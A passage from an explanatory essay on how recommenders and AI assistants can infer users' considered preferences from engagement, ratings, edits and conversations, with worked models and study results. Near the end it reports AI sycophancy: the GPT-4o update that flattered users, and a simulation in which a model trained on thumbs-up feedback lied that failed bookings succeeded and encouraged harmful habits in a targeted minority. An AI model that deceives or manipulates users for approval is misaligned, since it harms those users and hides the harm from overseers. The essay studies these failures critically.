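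- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

Until interest runs out, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. The reflective self then wants to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives

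net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and visits the platform only if the net value isn't negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, some invented feeds compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
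| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

As moreishness rises, sessions double in length while their value falls from 5 to zero, and then the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if a platform can vary only p, the feed that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net value of zero. The platform can't detect the falling value from session length, because a session of eight items can be worth either 2 or 8 to the user.

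Making a feed less moreish isn't always an improvement, since content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v were 2 + p in the example, net value would peak at 6.5 when p is about 0.55. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.90, where sessions average 14.5 items and again have no net value.

Engagement can also mislead when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If v falls from 2 to 1.4 while q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user watches ten videos instead of five but gains 4 instead of 5. They prove that whenever maximising engagement leaves users worse off than they could be, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the content that is best for users, or less valuable per item but slower to satisfy.

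A limited choice has a similar effect. Someone who loves opera may watch popular comedies because the service offers nothing they like more, and leave the same log as a comedy fan. Offering a few operas early on would reveal the difference. A service that expects to keep the viewer for years loses little by making a few recommendations that most viewers ignore.

All of this assumes that a person's actual preferences are those of their reflective self, as Kleinberg and colleagues say openly. That assumption fits the guest with the chips better than it fits someone who meant to read the news, spent the evening laughing at kitten videos, and doesn't mind.

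### Clues outside the session

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because average session length can rise while total viewing falls. Suppose two users see the moreish feed, and time elsewhere is worth 1 per item to the first and 1.2 to the second. Both visit, and each watches eight items. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the second user stops visiting and the first watches nine items. Average session length among visitors rises from eight items to nine, but total viewing falls from 16 to nine.

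They also suggest watching how users respond when a service changes its design. A suggested break has little effect on people who are still interested, but it gives people who are only hooked a chance to leave. If many users leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences need an assumption about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which can't be derived from the behavioural data.

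### Reading value from return visits

In the two-self model, a user either visits or doesn't, so the platform may learn of a problem only after the user has left. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) instead model a rate of return that rises and falls with the user's experience. They reason that useful sessions keep bringing people back for a long time, while the pull of sessions that merely make people want more soon fades.

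Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such processes for earthquakes and aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and the expected number of visits per day at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over the user's past visits, at times t′, and μ is the rate of visits that no earlier session prompted. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive pull of a past session, and the second is the pull of its utility. Each α is the expected number of return visits that the session directly prompts through that pull, and each β is the rate at which the pull fades. The model assumes β₁ is greater than β₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster.

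Both α's depend on what the user saw. Agarwal and colleagues describe each item with a list of numbers, v, and average these over the session. Each user has two lists of weights, u₁ for moreishness and u₂ for utility, and α₁ = φ(v · u₁) and α₂ = φ(v · u₂), where φ is a fixed function. The analyst knows the items' features, which likes and watch time can help describe, and estimates the users' weights only from when people return.

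To see why timing can separate the two channels, compare a clickbait session with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.05 and a useful session with α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.3. Let the impulsive pull fade at a rate of 2 per day and the pull of utility at 0.1 per day:

| Session | Extra visits per day, just afterwards | Extra visits per day, three days later | Return visits prompted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.805 | 0.006 | 0.45 |
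| Useful | 0.230 | 0.023 | 0.40 |

Counting return visits would favour clickbait. An analyst who knew the decay rates could instead use the visit rates just after a session and three days later, which give two equations to solve for α₁ and α₂. The actual method estimates all the parameters at once by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded visit times most probable. The likelihood is the product of λ at each visit, multiplied by exp(−∫λ dt) to account for the stretches without visits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method identifies the two components uniquely under what they call mild conditions.

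The proof shows that a pull that fades quickly can be separated from one that fades slowly. Treating the slow pull as utility is a further assumption that no record of visits can test. The method also needs a lot of data, because three days after the clickbait session the extra visit rate is only about one per 175 days. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with simulated users who returned for the reasons the model assumes. In those tests, it recovered the two sets of weights from observed visits, and recommendations based on estimated utility gave users much more utility than recommendations based on engagement.

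*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also connects utility to the timing of visits. In its model, a user's rate of engagement rises when an item's utility exceeds a natural rate of decay and falls when it doesn't. Alone, this would mean that good recommendations increase engagement for ever, so the model adds a hidden level of interest that stabilises consumption. An analyst who ignored interest could mistake a user who has had enough for one who is dissatisfied.

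### Habit

People also return to a service out of habit, which can persist for weeks after an evening of moreish content. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addictive behaviour from their model because an addicted user's return may have little to do with the quality of past visits.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that temporarily paying people to use social media less reduced their use even after the payments ended. They interpret this as evidence of habit. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced their use substantially. Using a model, they attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the study as a sign that habit may play a major role in overconsumption. Their own model leaves out habit because it assumes that users don't change.

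The persistent effect is compatible with the return-time model. In a Hawkes process, past visits prompt future ones, so a few weeks of fewer visits would lower the later visit rate even if people came back only for the utility. The limits people set on their own future use are harder to explain that way. These people evidently don't endorse all of their use, so an analyst can't assume that every lasting pull reflects value.

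Habit does more damage to the estimates when its strength varies with content. In the example above, suppose that every session also prompts 0.2 return visits through a habit that fades as slowly as utility. The estimated utility is then 0.25 for clickbait and 0.5 for the useful session. Both figures are too high, but their order and the difference between them are right. If clickbait instead builds a habit worth 0.4 visits and useful content builds one worth 0.1, the estimates become 0.45 and 0.4, and a recommender that relied on them would choose clickbait.

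### Combining choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings as well as behaviour. In their model, every item has an enrichment u, its inherent value to the user, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score and later rates it according to a feedback score:

choice score = λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

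feedback score = λ_F · u + (1 − λ_F) · v

The central assumption is that λ_F is greater than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation can still affect ratings, as long as it affects them less than it affects choices.

With λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 0.75, a documentary (u = 8, v = 2) has a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5, while a reality show (u = 4, v = 8) has scores of 7 and 5. The user therefore picks the show but would rate the documentary higher. An analyst who knows both scores and both weights can solve for the enrichment, which here is (3 × feedback score − choice score)/2, or 8 for the documentary and 4 for the show. Treating the ratings as pure enrichment would understate the difference in enrichment as 1.5 instead of 4.

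The weights are harder to identify. For any one user, the same scores would also result if ratings reflected only enrichment, choices reflected only temptation, and u and v equaled the two scores. The analyst has to choose between these explanations by relying on the structure the model assumes for values across users and items. Anwar and colleagues represent each user and each item by short lists of numbers and fit everything together. They also assume that the platform knows when a user turned down all its recommendations and can find out, perhaps from a brief survey, how enriching people's alternatives are on average.

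The alternatives matter because a recommendation does good only if the person takes it up. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. With complete information, the best policy recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets if they decline:

P(accept) · u(item) + (1 − P(accept)) · u(alternative)

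If the alternative has an average choice score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the user accepts the documentary 7% of the time and the reality show 98% of the time. If the alternative has an enrichment of 3, recommending the documentary gives an expected enrichment of 3.3, and recommending the show gives 4.0. A popular science programme with a choice score of u = 6 and an enrichment of v = 5 does better than both, at 4.8. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9, the documentary ranks first because the user will probably ignore it and study.

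Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 alternatives. Their recommender gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it estimated the values from past data. When the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings because it at least kept users away from the worse alternatives.

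The test on MovieLens film ratings is weaker than it sounds. The dataset doesn't record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the recommendations and choices. They assumed that the ratings contained no temptation, fitted the model, and then treated the fitted values as the truth about the simulated viewers. Their recommender had full knowledge of this simulated world, and they had already proved that its policy was the best possible there, so it was almost certain to win. The paper describes the result as applying to real items and real users, but the recommendations were never shown to real people.

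### One trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) also use some signals to interpret others. Anwar and colleagues describe the method as using a particular behaviour, such as pressing a "show me less of this" button, as an anchor for inferring value instead of engagement.

Suppose, for simplicity, that people press the button on 2% of the videos they don't value and never on videos they do value. If they press it on 0.4% of the videos they watch to the end, then 0.4/2, or 20%, of those videos had no value to them. If they press it on 1.2% of the videos they abandon halfway, 60% of those had no value. The platform can then estimate value from watch time, which it has for every video, even though hardly anyone presses the button. Without knowing the 2% figure, it could still conclude that abandoned videos are three times as likely as finished ones to have no value to the viewer.

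This calculation works only if pressing the button depends solely on whether the video had value, not on how the person watched it. If people who abandon a video swipe away before they notice the button, they might press it on only 0.3% of those videos. The platform would then conclude that 85% of abandoned videos were valuable, a higher share than for the videos people finished.

The calculation also assumes that the button means the same thing to everyone, but at least one participant in the music experiment described earlier pressed "dislike" on videos they enjoyed. Interaction-grounded learning, which researchers applied to recommendation in 2022, tries to learn what signals mean for each user separately. It still needs an assumption that connects signals to satisfaction, for the same reason that a reversed planner with a reversed reward fits any behaviour.

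### Asking people about their tweets

The most direct method is to show people what the system chose for them and ask whether they want it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. The researchers scored yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1.

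Using real people's timelines matters because of a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts. As *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes it, the algorithm may only reflect preferences it has learned from users, so an audit that doesn't account for user behaviour can't show what the algorithm adds.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

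| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |

Participants rated tweets from the engagement-based timeline only slightly higher overall, and rated its political tweets lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this timeline, so an analyst relying on behaviour would conclude that they prefer it.

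The study compares two selections of tweets, so it doesn't show how well any one person's clicks match their answers. The most recent tweets are also a demanding standard, because they come from accounts people had already chosen to follow. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that participant had rated highest, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement-based timeline. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The timeline was also less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the participant's opponents.

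In the study by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by stated preference showed people more from their own political side, which suggests that reflection does not always make people more open-minded. An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion, found instead that ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate and not just an impulse. They also note that they had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and that participants might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile to the other side without showing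 people more tweets from their own side.

### Requests in plain language

Rating tweets one by one is tedious, and a rating says nothing about what was missing from the selection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type a request instead, such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives". Their recommender gives each item the score

Σ w_k · f_k(u, i) + w_control · v(u, i, r)

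The sum is an ordinary recommender's score for user u and item i, a weighted combination of signals such as the predicted chance of a like. The added term v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request r, and w_control determines how much the request counts. In the experiments, the researchers combined the item's rank on each part, which worked better than combining the raw scores.

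Having a language model judge every item for every request would take far too long. Carroll and colleagues therefore used one language model to write requests that MovieLens users might make and another to score how well films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They trained a faster model to imitate these scores, so the system needs to run a language model only once for each new request. When asked for films with a green ogre, it returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

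In a large simulated test, the researchers paired MovieLens users and measured how closely one user's recommendations could be made to resemble the other's, using either genre and decade filters alone or those filters plus written requests. They report that the method consistently gave fine-grained control. Each target was a feed based on the other user's engagement, so the test shows how far users can move their recommendations, not whether the result matches anyone's considered preferences. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating platform, the system significantly increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction with recommendations compared with traditional controls, without reducing engagement.

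The training scores are a language model's ratings of how well a film fits a request, and the user might rate it differently. For example, the model's scores may not match what a user means by "respectful" in a request for "respectful posts with a different perspective". Choosing the value of w_control is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set such weights by A/B testing. If the test measures engagement, the platform will give people's requests only as much weight as increases their engagement, and behaviour will again override requests when the two conflict. The researchers mention that a platform could let users set the weight.

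### How far to trust the answers

Few users answer surveys. Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys generally produce orders of magnitude less data than logs, and Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use controls such as "see less often" buttons, which often don't work when used. A small sample would be enough if it were representative, but users who regret a session may be less likely to answer. If 60% of users regret their last session, and 2% of them answer a survey compared with 4% of everyone else, only 43% of the answers will express regret. Weighting can't correct this unless we know how response rates depend on the answer, and the survey doesn't measure that.

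People who answer questions about their preferences may describe the person they would like to be. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, an online DVD rental service, which found that people did not always watch films in the order they rented them. The rental order might reflect considered preferences that people set aside each evening for something more tempting, or it might reflect wishful thinking. The researcher did eventually watch *Lawrence of Arabia*, on a 15-hour flight with few alternatives. This suggests the wish to watch it was genuine, though acting on it took unusual circumstances.

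A feed can also influence people's survey answers. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so over time the algorithm changes the list of followed accounts that the study used as its baseline. If it can change whom people follow, it may also change which tweets they say they want. A survey can therefore find a considered preference that the person would not have formed without the system's steering. And if people know that their answers will affect later recommendations, some will answer strategically.

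People can also give careless answers. Participants in the Twitter study had to answer several questions about each of roughly twenty tweets. Milli and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks but say they can't rule out fatigue.

### Checking the estimate

Agarwal et al. and Anwar et al. each showed in simulation that a method recovers considered preferences when its assumptions hold. Violating the assumptions on purpose would be more informative. For example, a simulation could give users slow habits and measure how strong those habits must be before the return-time method starts to favor clickbait.

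With real people, an analyst can test the model's predictions about a policy that wasn't in the data used to fit it. In the two-self model, turning off autoplay should reduce p. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.5 in the earlier example, sessions should shrink from eight items to six, while the number people say they wanted to watch should stay at five. If that number also falls, the model's interpretation of the answers is wrong, and people may be adjusting them to match what they did. Accurate predictions of behaviour aren't enough, because a return-time model could predict visits very well even if what it measures as value is really habit.

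Surveys can also show how value changes with session length. Kleinberg and colleagues work out the expected pattern. Take a feed with v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, and imagine that people report the net value of each session accurately:

| Items in the session | Average net value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.7 |
| 30 | −5.7 |

If value rises and then falls as sessions get longer, this indicates that the content is valuable but also very moreish. If p is lower than q, long sessions mostly reflect lasting interest, and beyond some point value keeps rising with length. A platform therefore needs only enough answers from users to see the shape of this curve and decide how far to trust engagement for that kind of content.

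Regret is a natural check on impulse because it comes after the impulse has passed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how much they actually spend. In the two-self model, the difference is p/(1 − p), so someone who wanted to watch five items and watched eight has a p of 0.75. The difference doesn't measure v, but if W is 1, v must be at least 1.6 for the person to visit at all.

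Minimising regret would be a mistake, though, since people who never visit have nothing to regret. A feed can also be worth more to its users while causing more regret, as when v was 2 + p. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether users take more voluntary breaks as a platform optimises engagement, which would indicate that engagement is growing at their expense. To test an estimate of considered preferences, a platform could randomly assign some users to recommendations based on the estimate and others to recommendations based on engagement. The next day, it could ask both groups whether they were glad of the time they spent, and offer both a way to limit their future use. If recommendations based on the estimate serve considered preferences better, fewer people in the first group should want the limit, and they should not be giving up on the service altogether.

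## What changes when the system is an AI assistant that learns from its conversations?

An AI assistant's logs contain more direct evidence of what users want than a list of videos watched. Users tell an assistant such as ChatGPT what they want in their own words and can say what was wrong with a reply, while a video service has to make a special effort to ask. But people learn to phrase requests in ways that suit the assistant, and its replies can change both what they want and how they rate it.

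### What a conversation leaves behind

WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, has 478,498 conversations in English. The researchers behind *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found many near-duplicates and kept 384,336. A company's own log can also show which replies users rated, edited or copied. Each kind of entry has more than one explanation:

| Entry in the log | What it seems to show | Another explanation |
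|---|---|---|
| Rephrased prompt | The reply missed the point | The user had a new idea after reading it |
| Edited draft | The user prefers the new version | The user corrected an error of fact |
| Thumbs-up | The reply was useful | The reply agreed with the user |
| Copied text | The user wanted to keep it | The user wanted to show a friend a mistake |
| Abandoned chat | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |

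Developers can use these signals to train a reward model, which scores each reply. *WildReward* (2026) does this with real conversations, where feedback is mostly implicit. It adds a step to recover implicit signs of approval and another to check whether a refusal was justified on safety grounds. The second step relies on a judgement from outside the log, because a user who wanted dangerous instructions may be as annoyed by a proper refusal as by a bad answer.

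Users don't copy every reply they like, a problem familiar from recommenders. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as the result of both liking a reply and acting on it. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of those, and like 80% of replies in casual conversation but copy only 5% of those. The copy rates are 30% and 4%, so factual answers look far more popular even though users like them less. Dividing the copy rates by 0.5 and 0.05 recovers the true figures, but the analyst needs another source for those two numbers, as with the propensities of film ratings.

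### Turning edits into a description

When someone edits a draft before using it, the log holds both what the assistant offered and what the user preferred to it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turn such pairs into written descriptions of the user's preferences. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives all the edits to a document, and that this preference depends on the context. Someone might want bullet points in study notes and an informal tone in emails to friends. The assistant tries to keep the total cost of editing low:

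total cost = Σ Δ(y_t, y′_t)

Here y_t is the assistant's draft in round t and y′_t is the user's version. Δ is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Deleting a five-token closing from an email gives Δ = 5.

The algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and builds up a store of descriptions:

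1. Find the k past documents most similar to the new one.
2. Have the language model combine the descriptions stored with those documents into one.
3. Write a draft that follows the combined description.
4. Measure how much the user edits the draft.
5. If the cost is at or below a threshold, store the description again with the new document. Otherwise, have the language model explain the edits as a preference, and store that.

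Users can read these descriptions and correct them, which would be hard to do with the parameters of a neural network.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and turning notes into emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated the users, who had a different hidden preference for each of five kinds of document and four kinds of notes. The table compares some of the methods. A description counts as a match if its wording is closer to the true preference for that kind of document or notes than to any of the others, so guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

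| Method | Summaries: edit cost | Summaries: matches | Emails: edit cost | Emails: matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| CIPHER, one similar document | 37,637 | 57% | 12,634 | 49% |
| CIPHER, five similar documents | 35,811 | 48% | 8,391 | 36% |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

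Using a single description for every context made summaries worse than no learning at all. CIPHER reduced the edit cost in both tasks, by as much as 73% for emails. But the version with the lowest edit cost did not have the best descriptions. Gao and colleagues tested two similarity measures on both tasks, and in three of the four comparisons, using five documents instead of one lowered both the edit cost and the share of matches. Results varied considerably across the three runs, so these differences are uncertain, but a low edit cost does not prove that the assistant has found the right preference.

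Users edit a draft only when the improvement is worth the effort, so an unedited draft may still contain things they dislike. CIPHER nevertheless treats a lightly edited draft as confirmation that it inferred their preferences correctly, so a person who dislikes emojis but is too busy to delete two of them will get more emojis next time.

The simulated users couldn't reveal this weakness because they edited every draft that didn't satisfy their preference. Three human participants also edited drafts, but to fit preferences the researchers had assigned, so the study didn't test whether CIPHER can learn a person's own preferences. The assistant's draft may also pull a real user's edited text towards it, as a displayed rating pulls the rating a user gives.

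### Learning from the next message

Most conversations contain no edited draft, but many contain a complaint or a correction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages without first converting them into ratings. They show a language model the user's next message as if it had been available before the reply, and measure how this changes the probability of each token in that reply:

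score = log [P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation)]

Both probabilities are also conditioned on the earlier tokens in the reply. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no answer. The assistant says yes and adds an explanation, and the user repeats the instruction. If the repeated instruction lowers the probability of a token in the explanation from 0.5 to 0.05, the token's score is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, that token's score is about 0.4, and training makes it more likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay near zero.

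The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. They then tested the models on standard benchmarks:

| Training | General replies (AlpacaEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
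| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

Real conversations therefore contain a usable signal, but the gains shrink without the selection, and the smaller model got worse at maths and coding. These benchmarks measure general quality, not whether the model now gives WildChat's users what they wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a whole reply's score equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. This holds only under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses the response.

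The researchers tested personalisation on simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual replies, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. It would presumably also adapt to a real user whose preferences had changed because of what the assistant said.

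The method also depends on how the model reacts to criticism. If a user mistakenly insists that a correct answer is wrong, a model that tends to give in will assign that answer a lower probability after seeing the objection, and training could make the concession permanent. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users' messages may reward misleading replies and that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

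### Prompts written for a particular model

A prompt reflects both the user's goal and what the user thinks the model can do. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by giving people the goal. Each of 1,893 participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts.

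Participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened over successive attempts. Participants got their model and target at random, but an analyst who saw only the prompts might conclude that the DALL-E 3 group wanted more detailed pictures.

The DALL-E 3 group's images were also closer to the targets, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model accounted for 0.0084 of the improvement, and better prompts for the other 0.0079. The second figure is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a margin of error of about ±0.007. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not detectably improve the images from DALL-E 2, so users of the older model had little reason to write them.

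In a log from a weak assistant, people's wishes will therefore look less specific than they are, and anything they have stopped asking for will be missing. Someone who wants charts but has seen the assistant draw them badly may never ask for one again, and will then look the same in the log as someone who doesn't want them.

Having a second model fill in the missing detail is risky. In the experiment, GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because it added extraneous detail or changed the meaning. An analyst who has only the rewritten prompts would attribute GPT-4's additions to the user.

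### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

Users may not know what to ask for until they have tried several things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this by adapting a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In the paper's version, the human requests an arm, an assistant decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the reward. The assistant sees only the requests and has to infer from them what the human likes.

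If the human already knows the best arm and requests it more often than any other, the assistant can pull the most requested arm and will make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same rule can keep making mistakes forever if the human is still learning.

Suppose a user knows that an assistant's short replies satisfy them half the time, but doesn't know that detailed replies would satisfy them 80% of the time. The user tries a detailed reply, happens to get a poor one, and asks for short ones from then on. An assistant that follows the most frequent request will soon write only short replies. The log will show a clear preference for them, and the user will be satisfied 50% of the time instead of 80% without finding out that detailed replies would have been better.

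To correct this, the assistant has to keep giving some detailed replies, less and less often, so that the user learns their value. Chan and colleagues prove that this works if the user most often requests whichever option has done best so far. Their work also shows that good help can make inference harder when the assistant always gives what currently seems best, because the user never experiences the alternatives and later requests contain no new evidence about them.

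How much the requests must reveal can be calculated. With N options, an assistant that picks a wrong one with probability at most f needs requests that carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. For four options and a 10% error rate, this is 0.8 bits. No assistant can reach this level of accuracy if the user's requests are too random to convey that much.

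A user who makes poor choices alone can still be easy to help. Suppose a user repeats a request after every success and switches at random after every failure. Without help, this user never settles on the best option. But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last reply succeeded, so it has the same information as the user and can learn which option is best. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair earned 3.5 units less reward than they would have by always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 units less for the best unassisted strategy.

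Chan and colleagues also measured what happens when the assistant wrongly assumes that the user already knows the best option:

| How the simulated user learns | Change in total reward, assistant has the right model | Change in total reward, assistant assumes the user already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
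| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans exploration almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, help based on the wrong assumption was worse than no help. The small loss with the right model in the last row comes from imperfect training of the assistant. All these users are short computer programs, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know which strategies real people follow. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) studies a related task, in which a software agent suggests options and a person decides, and reports that an agent no better than the person can lower the person's performance.

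### When users' approval becomes the training signal

The assistant also adapts. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses put pleasing users ahead of good judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

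The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable replies. It believes this change weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, when combined with others, including changes to memory and to the use of fresher data. This early assessment gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

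Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, none of them specifically tracked sycophancy, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings and usage. They are a poor check on a model trained to earn approval, because any gap between approval and value affects both the test and the training. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

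Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulation that this process could go much further. They trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage the habit.

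In a more realistic version of the second setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly. Its average scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. An analyst who looks only at an average over all users can therefore miss that the feedback from a small group no longer reflects that group's interests.

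Remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved benchmark scores. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking example, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

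The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that most real people wouldn't reward such replies. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority would. The simulation shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how common the feedback is.

### Flattery, ratings and judgement

Experiments with people show how sycophancy affects ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to agree as much as possible, while the fourth got no extra instructions. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one version. Separately, they measured how often each version ended up with the right answer to factual questions when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one.

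| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions after which the user was less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| No extra instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| As agreeable as possible | 8.7% | 9.7% |

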